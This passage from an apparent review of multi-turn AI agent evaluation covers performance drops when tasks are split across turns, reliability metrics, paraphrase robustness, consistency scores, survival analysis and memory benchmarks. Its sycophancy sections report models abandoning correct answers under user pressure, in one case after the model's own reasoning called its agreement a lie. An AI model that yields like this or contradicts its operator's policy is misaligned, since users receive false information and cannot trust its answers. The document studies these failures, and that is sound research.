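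FULL and CONCAT differ only in wording and layout, so a gap between them shows how much rewording lowers performance, including the effect of any information lost when the task was cut into pieces. CONCAT and SHARDED contain the same pieces, so a gap between them shows how much spreading the task over turns lowers performance. This second comparison favours SHARDED on pass-or-fail tasks, because the model can answer after every piece and needs to be right only once, while in CONCAT it gets one attempt.

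### The 39% drop

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 instructions, ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling other software and solving maths problems. The other two, captioning tables and summarising documents, are scored from 0 to 100. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical.

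| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Software calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The shares in the last column average 62%, a drop of 38%. Across all 15 models, the average drop was 39%. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains only a small part of the drop.

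The 39% is a relative drop, so it sounds larger than the loss in points. GPT-4.1 lost an average of 27 points. Its 13-point loss on summaries is a 50% drop, while its 24-point loss on code is a 25% drop.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer do some tasks at all, or because it now succeeds only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi calculated two scores from the ten runs of each instruction and averaged them over instructions:

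aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

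They illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that solves nine of ten instructions every time in FULL and averages 60% in SHARDED. If, in SHARDED, it solves six instructions every time and the other four never, its aptitude drops from 90 to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

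That jump is so large because a pass-or-fail run can only score 0 or 100. The table shows the effect on one instruction run ten times, using the default percentile method in common statistics software.

| Successful runs out of ten | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
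| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second failure raises unreliability from 10 to 100, and six more change neither unreliability nor aptitude. If a model's chance of success falls from 95% to 70% on every instruction, its expected unreliability rises from about 12 to about 86, while its aptitude stays at almost exactly 100. Most models started near the top on the pass-or-fail tasks, so even a moderate, uniform loss of accuracy would have shown up almost entirely as unreliability. The finding that the models could still do most of the tasks on a good run still holds, but the 112% figure is a poor measure of how much worse a typical run became.

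Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in FULL. In SHARDED, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, probably because small early differences grow over the turns.

### Early answers that stick

Laban and Hayashi think that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep relying on them. In the snowball problem, a model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate might answer 3 hours. Once it is given the rate, it should start again and get 5 hours. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. The total of 4.2 hours is too low because it leaves out the melting during the extra time.

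In the code and maths conversations, models averaged 30.9 when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the problems models answer early may differ from the ones they wait to answer.

In a more convincing experiment, the simulated user ended each unsolved conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average on the four pass-or-fail tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its CONCAT score of 90.9. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the last message contained everything the model needed. The earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers, probably lowered the score.

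Spreading a task over turns does no harm if later pieces leave the earlier work intact. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time for translation, GPT-4o did no worse than when it got the whole document at once. On tasks that did require revising earlier work, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the instructions were split over two turns, and splitting them over as many as eight made little further difference.

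If old answers are the problem, starting a new conversation should help. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) automated this in *ERGO*. When a model's uncertainty about its next words rises sharply, their program has the model rewrite the user's messages as one request and answer it in a new conversation. GPT-4o's score on database queries rose from 42.3 to 95.7, and average performance across five models and five tasks improved by 56.6%. However, Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from the original study instead of rerunning those conversations. They also used three runs per instruction instead of ten, which makes their percentiles hard to compare with the original ones.

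### Repeats with newer models

The original models date from 2024 and early 2025, but some of their successors have the same problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from 91.1% in FULL to 48.5% in SHARDED, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. (The 91.1% is the average of GPT-5.2's four task scores in FULL, but the paper's table gives the average as 92.7%.) The paper reports no CONCAT scores, so the effect of rewording is unknown for these models.

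Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close this gap on their own. When a user leaves something out, the model has to guess what an average user would want. This explains a wrong answer in the second turn well, but not one in the last turn, when the user has supplied every piece. Training can also help a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that, among other things, teaches a model to put off answering in the early turns. It raised the SHARDED accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7%.

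Their experiments do support the idea that models mainly have trouble interpreting the conversation. Giving GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised its average only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Using another model call to rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised the average to 73.9%.

The loss was much smaller in a test of question answering with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used 750 questions that require several linked facts, and gave the models documents from a search program at every turn. Over 1.5 million conversations, the F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, fell by an average of 11.7% from FULL to SHARDED when the search used all the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7, and aptitude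 fell by only 1.9 points. Luna lost 5.4 points, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

The drop may be smaller because a short factual answer is easier to replace than a half-written program. The points lost at each stage show that the drop also had a different cause.

| Search method | Lost from FULL to CONCAT | Lost from CONCAT to SHARDED | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
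| HippoRAG, which picks out names first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of seven methods | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

On average, rewording accounted for the whole loss, and spreading the pieces over turns slightly reduced it. The loss was largest for the keyword search, presumably because the conversational pieces contained many words that don't help find the right document.

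Spreading the task over turns seems to have done some harm. When Handa and Azad compared cases in which both versions had found all the necessary documents, SHARDED still scored 11.6 points lower. A SHARDED conversation can mask this harm because it gives the search program several chances to find the right documents and the model several chances to answer, and only the best answer counts.

### Long conversations and long investigations

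Conversation length alone may do little damage. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, put 999 yes-or-no questions to three small models, either immediately or at the end of conversations of 6 to 21 turns. The final question was always complete, so the models didn't have to combine information from earlier turns. Those turns contained procedural remarks, related topics, vague references to made-up things, or hints at the wrong answer.

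In most combinations, accuracy held steady or improved as the conversation grew. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which was wrong more often and abstained less often the longer misleading hints went on. Neergaard and colleagues tested only small models on simple questions, but their results suggest that the content of earlier turns matters more than their number.

Working in many steps can even help when the agent chooses the steps. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 90 failures in large online systems and asked which component caused each one. In one setup, the model answered in one shot from a single package of evidence. Two agents instead searched the raw data step by step, one with database queries and the other with OpenAI's coding program Codex.

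Because each version ran only three times, Bi and colleagues adapted the two scores. Aptitude is the share of cases solved at least once, and unreliability is the share solved on some runs but not all. With GPT-6 Luna, the one-shot version never solved 26% of the cases, compared with 14% to 16% for the two agents. Unreliability was similar for all three, at 30% to 36%.

Replacing Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol mostly helped the two agents succeed consistently at tasks they had previously completed only some of the time. Their unreliability fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while their aptitude rose by only 2 to 7 points.

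Bi and colleagues describe the advantage of their multi-step agents as the opposite of what Laban and Hayashi found. The two results are compatible because "multi-turn" means something different in each. The snowball model has to answer before the user has revealed the whole problem. The failure-hunting agent is given its whole task at the start and chooses what to look at next, while the one-shot version receives only the evidence that fixed rules select.

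### The same request in other words

The comparison of FULL and CONCAT is already a test of rewording. Rabanser and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for agents. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and calculated

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrased requests / accuracy on original requests, 1)

If an agent solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones, its score is 0.9. If it solves 84% of the paraphrased ones, the ratio is 1.05 and the cap reduces it to 1.

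The cap makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are. Suppose wording has no effect, but chance moves the second accuracy from 80% to 76% half the time and to 84% the other half. The scores are then 0.95 and 1, so the agent averages 0.975 instead of 1. The ratio can also hide much of an agent's fragility. An agent that solves one half of the tasks in their original wording and the other half when they are reworded gets a perfect score, even though every result has changed.

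Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and separately changed details such as field names and date formats. Most models handled both well, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied considerably, and the newest models were only modestly better. They call this counterintuitive, since tool failures seem more serious than changes in wording.

A likely reason is that many tool faults are easy to notice. The agent gets an error message and can try again, and if each call fails independently 20% of the time, only 4% fail twice in a row. An agent that misreads a paraphrase gets no such message. One customer might ask to "move" her flight to Sunday, and another to "cancel Friday and book Sunday". If the agent takes the second request literally, it may cancel a non-refundable ticket without any tool returning an error.

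This example also shows that fair paraphrases are hard to write. The two customers may want the same thing, but the second did ask for a cancellation. If a paraphrase changes the meaning even slightly, a different result may be correct.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found almost the reverse pattern with two agents, GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold. They measured how often two versions of a task had the same pass-or-fail result. Agreement was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90 when they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. Changes to the working environment were more harmful. When tool calls had to be in XML instead of the usual JSON, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% because it kept producing invalid XML.

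The two studies' results probably differ because they changed the environment to different degrees. An agent can work as usual after a field is renamed, but a new output format can make every call fail. The studies also used different measures. Agreement between pass-or-fail results also drops when an agent varies from run to run on identical instructions, so an agreement of 0.80 under paraphrasing is hard to interpret without the figure for exact repeats. If that is also 0.80, the new wording has had no measurable effect.

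Raj and colleagues also paraphrased some programming tasks three, six and ten times in succession, and accuracy gradually declined. They treat every version as equivalent to the original, but after ten rewrites some instructions may have lost a detail that the agent needed. A person should check the instructions before attributing the decline to the agent.

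## Does an agent stay true to its instructions and its own earlier statements?

An agent can stop following its instructions during a conversation even when the instructions haven't changed. If an airline's agent calls a ticket non-refundable and later promises a full refund, it violates the airline's policy and contradicts its own earlier statement. An agent can also violate its instructions without contradicting itself, or the reverse, so evaluators score the two separately.

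### Three scores for one conversation

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces three scores for the consistency of simulated users. A small language model plays a written persona, such as a patient with depression or a student with a preferred way of learning, in conversation with another model, and an LLM judge looks for contradictions. The scores also work for an agent if its written policy replaces the persona. Consistent simulated users matter when testing agents, because a simulated customer who changes her story halfway through can make a good agent fail.

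Prompt-to-line consistency compares each reply with the persona:

prompt-to-line = (1 / T) × sum of J(P, r_t) over all T replies

P is the prompt that contains the persona, r_t is reply number t, and J is 1 if the judge finds the two consistent and 0 if not. Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the same speaker's earlier ones:

line-to-line = (1 / (T − 1)) × sum over t = 2 to T of the lowest J(r_i, r_t) for any earlier reply i

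Because the formula takes the lowest value, a reply that conflicts with a single earlier reply scores 0, even if it fits all the others. For Q&A consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments), and the model answers them at every point in the conversation:

Q&A consistency = answers that match the persona / (T × K)

Suppose a model gives five replies. If two conflict with the persona, its prompt-to-line score is 3/5, or 0.6. If one of the last four conflicts with something it said before, its line-to-line score is 3/4, or 0.75. If 20 of its 25 answers match the persona, its Q&A score is 0.8.

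In one published conversation, the model is prompted to play Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. When his partner asks about his background, Ethan says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. When she asks about a memorable rescue, he describes climbing down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. The second reply is consistent with the first, so it should pass the line-to-line test, although Abdulhai and colleagues print only the persona verdicts for this conversation. It fails the persona test because it contradicts the background given in the prompt.

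Ethan's prompt-to-line score is still 0.6. His other three replies are about the same invented job, but the judge sees each reply on its own, and a Wisconsin environmentalist might well talk about teaching people to care for the wilderness. The score can therefore miss statements that depend on an earlier false one. The line-to-line score can miss a different problem, because nearly identical replies are unlikely to contradict each other. In another conversation, a model playing a woman from West Virginia copied its partner's sentence about the parks around Duluth and repeated it almost word for word until the end.

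| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Chat partner | Gemma-2B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Student | Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Student | Gemma-2B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Patient | Llama-8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Patient | Gemma-2B | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Llama's scores as a chat partner show Ethan's pattern on a larger scale. It almost never contradicted itself but often contradicted its persona. Abdulhai and colleagues describe line-to-line consistency as uniformly high, but Llama scored only 0.68 as a patient. They also observed that Llama gave more complex replies than the other models, which creates more chances for contradiction.

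The Q&A score is the hardest to interpret. The model can see the persona when it answers the questions, so it could tell its partner that it comes from the Pacific Northwest and still pick "Wisconsin" from the list. In open conversation, the judge and the human raters agreed on only 49.6% of Q&A cases.

Line-to-line scores also depend on the length of the conversation. If any two replies have a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs, the tenth reply has about a 9% chance of conflicting with an earlier one and the thirtieth about 25%. A comparison between a chatty agent and a brief one should use conversations of the same length.

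Training Llama with the prompt-to-line score as its reward raised that score by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. The researchers summarise this as reducing inconsistency by over 55%, which differs from the percentage rise in the score. If the chat partner's score started at 0.62, a 58.5% rise would take it to about 0.98 and remove about 95% of the inconsistency.

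They also concede that the scores may penalise reasonable changes, since real people change their minds and patients sometimes get better. The same problem arises with agents. If the customer moves her flight from Sunday to Monday, the agent should contradict its earlier statement about the day. A judge can only recognise that the contradiction is correct if it sees her messages as well as the agent's.

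### When does the first break happen?

An average over replies doesn't show when an agent first made a mistake. If a 20-turn conversation contains one self-contradiction, its line-to-line score is the same whether the contradiction comes in turn 2 or turn 20. But if it comes in turn 2, the customer may rely on a false statement for the rest of the conversation.

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live or stay healthy after a treatment, including patients who leave the study early. For an agent, the event is the first break in consistency, and turns take the place of months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives the chance that a conversation is still unbroken after turn t:

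S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over all turns up to t

Here d is the number of conversations that break at a turn, and n is the number that were still running and unbroken just before that turn. Suppose that, of ten conversations, one breaks at turn 3, one ends unbroken at turn 4, and two break at turn 5.

| Turn | Running and unbroken before it | Break | End unbroken | Estimate after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
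| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.675 |

The conversation that ended at turn 4 is "censored" because the evaluator knows that it held for four turns but not whether it would have held in the fifth. It counts towards n up to turn 4 and then drops out. Counting it as a failure would lower the result to 6/10, and assuming that it would have held in turn 5 would raise the result to 7/10.

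Counting a conversation that ends early as a failure would be the worse mistake, because conversations often end early when the customer has got what she wanted. An agent that finished every task in four turns without a contradiction would then have a survival rate of zero at turn 5.

The estimate assumes that conversations that ended early were just as likely to break as those that continued. That may be wrong for customer service. If customers hang up when an agent starts to sound confused, the conversations that drop out are the risky ones, and the estimate is too high. If easy requests finish early, the later part of the curve describes mostly hard requests, and the estimate is too low for a typical request. A fixed turn limit avoids this problem because it cuts off all conversations at the same point.

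The hazard is the chance that a conversation breaks at a given turn if it hasn't broken already. In the example, it is 10% at turn 3 and 25% at turn 5. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this approach to conversations with adversarial questions. The event is the model's first wrong answer, and conversations that are still correct after eight turns are censored. Several warning signs multiplied the risk by different amounts at different turns, so a single figure for how much each one raises the risk could be misleading.

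### Is taking a reward early inconsistent?

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses survival analysis on 84,540 runs of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent says either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ends the run with one marshmallow, and waiting to the end earns two. The researchers tested eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They varied the persona's age and appetite, whether the agent could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

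The agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. (The paper gives 17.6%, perhaps because it averages over conditions.) About 6% ate at the first opportunity, after which the risk was low. The timing differed between models, and two models with the same overall rate could eat at very different times. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly ate in the first few steps, while Llama-3.1-8B had a second peak near the end.

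Bogdanov and colleagues treat eating early as a failure of consistency, which is questionable because the rules let the agent eat at any time and the agent never promises to wait. Preferring one marshmallow now to two later may be impatient, but it doesn't contradict anything. In many runs, it even fits the instructions. A model told to play a child who craves marshmallows would do well on a prompt-to-line test if it ate one at once. The odds of eating at a given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. If the adult had a 1% chance, the child's would be about 8%. When the researchers removed the personas, nearly all the agents waited to the end.

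Eating the marshmallow late is better evidence of inconsistency than eating it early. The larger reward gets closer with each step, so an agent with stable preferences that chose to wait at the start has even more reason to wait later. In one published run, GPT-4o-mini waited until step 17 and then ate the marshmallow with only a few steps left. A stable preference can hardly explain that, but chance might, because the temperature was 0.5 and an agent with a tiny probability of eating at each step will occasionally eat late. An evaluator could measure consistency more directly by asking the agent at the start whether it intends to wait, then counting how often it says yes but eats anyway.

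The researchers looked for contradictions in the reasoning that agents wrote just before eating. A simple text search found statements in favour of both waiting and eating in fewer than 2% of these texts. The share rose from 0.43% in the quarter of texts with the fewest words such as "because", "if" and "but" to 1.89% in the quarter with the most. The researchers conclude that more elaborate reasoning goes with more inconsistency, but their method partly produces this result, because weighing two options also requires words like "if" and "but".

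### Keeping track of commitments

Most agents' commitments are explicit. The flight agent must get the customer's consent before changing a booking, look up the booking before quoting a fee, and get her onto a suitable flight. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests similar rules in interactive stories. The agent narrates a story based on a film plot while another language model plays a character and tries to skip ahead or rewrite events.

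Each of the 100 stories has a list of established facts and three types of commitment. An invariant must stay true for part of the story (the player remains undercover until exposed). An ordering rule requires one event to happen before another (the alliance comes before the betrayal). An achievement is a goal the story must reach (the player obtains the evidence). An LLM judge checks every reply for conflicts with the facts, the commitments or the player's latest action. If a second check confirms a conflict, the run ends. Otherwise, the judge updates the list of facts and the story continues, up to a limit of 100 turns.

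In 42% of the stories, the best model, GPT-5.2, had no conflict in the first 20 turns. The table shows its results and those of three other models from 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Fact conflicts per 100 turns | Runs with a commitment conflict | Commitments satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 1.2 | 24% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 3.5 | 32% | 13.4% |
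| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 8.3 | 47% | 10.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 22.9 | 54% | 5.2% |

The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows that the conflict rate by run can greatly understate differences between models. Kimi's rate is less than twice GPT-5.2's by run but about 19 times as high by turn, because GPT-5.2 usually kept going far longer before its first conflict.

DeepSeek survived about half as many turns as GPT-5.2 but satisfied more commitments, because it moved the plot along faster. A narrator can avoid many contradictions by letting very little happen, just as a customer-service agent can by never quoting a fee, so the share of satisfied commitments is a useful check on the survival rate. All the models scored poorly on this measure, and only isolated runs reached every goal.

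The hostile player accounts for part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's average run lengthened from 22 to 46 turns, and the share of runs with a commitment conflict fell from 26% to 9%. But no run reached all the goals, and the share with a fact conflict fell only from 60% to 56%. The narrator therefore often contradicted established facts even when the player wasn't trying to cause this. Some of these contradictions may come from forgetting, which requires a separate test.

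### Changing an answer under pressure

Users also push back on answers they don't like. The flight customer might insist that changes are free, and the agent might eventually agree with her. Researchers call it sycophancy when an agent gives up a correct or well-supported answer to please the user.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, introduced two measures of sycophancy. The turn of flip is the first turn at which a reply departs from the position the model should hold, averaged over conversations. The number of flips is how often the position changes from one reply to the next. Suppose that in a five-turn conversation, one agent holds its position for two turns and then gives it up for the rest. Another gives it up in turn 3, returns to it in turn 4 and gives it up again in turn 5. Both first flip at turn 3, but the first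 agent flips once and the second flips three times.

In their debate test, the user repeated the same disagreement four times without offering an argument. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, changed sides almost immediately and did so 2.63 times on average. GPT-4o and o3-mini hardly ever changed sides, averaging 0.08 and 0.01 changes.

Five turns may be too few to show how firmly newer models hold a position. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued with the model for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. The user either believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, or took a stereotype for granted. The model "collapsed" when it stated the user's belief as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions did not count.

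| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Tang and colleagues count these as collapses at turn 1 but list them separately, since the model had no correct answer to abandon. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which could have affected its own score.

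They also report the average turn of collapse, counting conversations that did not collapse as if they had done so at the turn limit. For GPT-5.6 Terra and false beliefs, this average is 4.6 with a limit of 5 turns and 14.7 with a limit of 25. The model is no firmer with the higher limit, so the average means little unless the limit is also given. The collapse rates are easier to use. No conversation left the test early for any reason other than collapse, so Terra's Kaplan-Meier estimate after 25 turns is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35.

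Few real customers would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the five-turn rates are probably closer to everyday use, but the 25-turn test provides evidence about why models give in. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out, so loss of the earlier information can't explain a case like this.

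### Justified correction or giving way?

A flip can be correct, as when the agent misquotes the fee as $60 and changes its answer after the customer points to the policy that sets it at $40. A plain count of flips doesn't separate such corrections from cases where the agent gives in to a customer who is wrong.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier test that counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, and show that it can overcount. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, the test flagged 40 of 400 conversations. The researchers' own judge cleared 20 of these, and they read all 20 by hand. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the other eleven, it had reworded a correct answer and the grader had misread it.

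Their own benchmark has separate rules for pressure and evidence. A model must keep a supported position if the user only insists, gets upset or claims authority, and it must revise the position if the user supplies relevant new evidence. They tested eight models in conversations with five user messages each. On average, the models broke the pressure rule in 33% of the sycophancy conversations. None of them broke the evidence rule, so the benchmark can confirm that a model updates when it should but can't rank these models on that ability.

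Instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first reduced its overall sycophancy rate, which also covers flattery and one-sided use of evidence, from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the share of conversations in which Astra mishandled the user's feelings, for instance by ignoring them, rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

Even without pushback, a model may change its answer when someone asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replay each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted:

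effect of pushback = flip rate with the objection − flip rate without it

If an agent changes its answer in 40% of replays with an objection and 25% of replays without one, the objection accounts for only 15 percentage points. The replays without an objection matter as a control because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems when nobody objected.

On problems with a known answer, they also compare how often a model gives up wrong answers and right ones:

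truth effect = flip rate for wrong answers − flip rate for right answers

A model that flips 80% of the time, whether its first answer was right or wrong, will correct many mistakes, but its truth effect is 0. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a truth effect of +51 points. It often worked through the problem again under pressure, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 had a truth effect of −17 points, meaning it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. When it flipped, it usually showed no new calculation. A single flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's changes to right answers.

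The wording of the objection also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names a different answer, without testing how these choices affect the score. Huang and Zhang tested the last two on moral questions. GPT-5-mini moved by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku moved less under the opposite opinion (13 points) than under mild questioning (22). Across ten models, the ranking under one kind of pressure had almost no relation to the ranking under the other.

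### Composite drift indices

Some researchers want one number that warns them when an agent's behaviour is changing over weeks or months. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. It has twelve parts in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural limits

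Each group's score is the average of three parts. The behavioural limits group, for example, combines output length, new kinds of error and how often a person has to step in. The system calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

In a simulation of 847 workflows, Rath found that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that the success rate of drifting systems fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath also reports an 81.5% reduction in drift from three proposed remedies. Because Rath modelled how agents might behave and did not run real ones, these figures reflect the model's assumptions and are not evidence that deployed agents would drift or improve at these rates. The small p-values don't make the results stronger evidence about real agents, because simulating more cases can make a simulated difference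 statistically significant.

The index could still be useful for real logs, but its weights are a matter of judgement and can hide serious problems. If people had to override every action while the other eleven parts stayed perfect, the index would be 1 − 0.20/3, or about 0.93, well above the alarm threshold. The index can also falsely signal drift when an agent starts badly and then learns to use the right tools, because Rath compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions.

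## How is memory for earlier turns measured?

If the flight agent books the 8:15 p.m. flight, it has ignored the customer's 6 p.m. limit, but the booking alone doesn't show why. In a six-turn conversation, the model can still read her first message, so it probably overlooked the limit. Over months of conversations, the history becomes too long or too expensive to read in full. Many agents therefore use a memory system, a program that saves notes about the user and searches them when a new message arrives. Such a system may have failed to save the limit or failed to find it later.

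### Stored, found, updated and used

Suppose the customer says in March that she must land by 6 p.m., then says in May that 7 p.m. is fine. An evaluator can check whether the notes contain a time limit (storage), whether a search for her latest arrival time finds it (retrieval), whether the system gives the new time instead of the old one (updating), and whether the agent books a flight that lands by then (use).

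Most tests only ask a question at the end, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these points. A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the fact in a task. *Keep It InMind* (2026) therefore tests each fact with a direct question and an indirect one. An indirect question might be a request for a satay recipe from a user who earlier mentioned a peanut allergy. A separate LLM judge, which doesn't see the agent's answer, checks whether the search found the allergy.

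*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) estimates how much of the failure comes from memory. With a small memory, the needed fact reached the model, an old one called FLAN-T5-large, for 47.3% of the questions. The model answered 36.3% correctly and failed on 12.7% even though it had the fact. Lost facts therefore account for about 51 of the 63.7 points of failure, or four in five. (The paper says five in six, but that includes a few questions the model got right without the fact.)

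In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya call an error confabulation when the model receives the fact but still answers incorrectly, and omission when the model admits that it couldn't find the information. Better search can fix omission but not confabulation. Their other two types are commission and distortion. In the usual psychological sense, commission means reporting something that never happened, and distortion means changing a detail of something that did.

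Few tests measure whether agents can use memory in real tasks. *MemoryArena* (2026) does this by checking whether an agent can complete a later task with information it gathered in an earlier one.

### When the right word is in the wrong answer

The easiest way to mark an answer is to search it for the expected words. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) uses this kind of rule for one of its tests. An answer passes if it contains the reference answer, or if it is at least three characters long and appears inside the reference answer.

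Suppose the customer said that she prefers an aisle seat, and the reference answer is "aisle". The reply "I have no record of whether you prefer an aisle or a window seat" passes, although the agent has denied knowing the fact. The reply "Not by the window and not in the middle" is correct but fails. The second half of the rule also causes mistakes. For example, the answer "York" passes when the reference is "New York".

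Long answers are more likely to include the right word by accident, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced word matching with an LLM judge in *CMI-Mem*.

### LongMemEval and its six question types

Many researchers start with *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its own history of separate conversations between a user and an assistant. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a longer version has 500 conversations and about 1.5 million tokens. The relevant facts come up in passing. For example, a user might mention that their car is new while asking for help with car insurance.

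Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, give the number of questions of each type.

| Question type | What the system must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | Recall something the user said | 70 |
| Single session, assistant | Recall something the assistant said | 56 |
| Single session, preference | Apply the user's taste to a new request | 30 |
| Knowledge update | Give the latest value of a fact that changed | 78 |
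| Multi-session | Combine facts from several conversations | 133 |
| Temporal reasoning | Order events or work out intervals | 133 |

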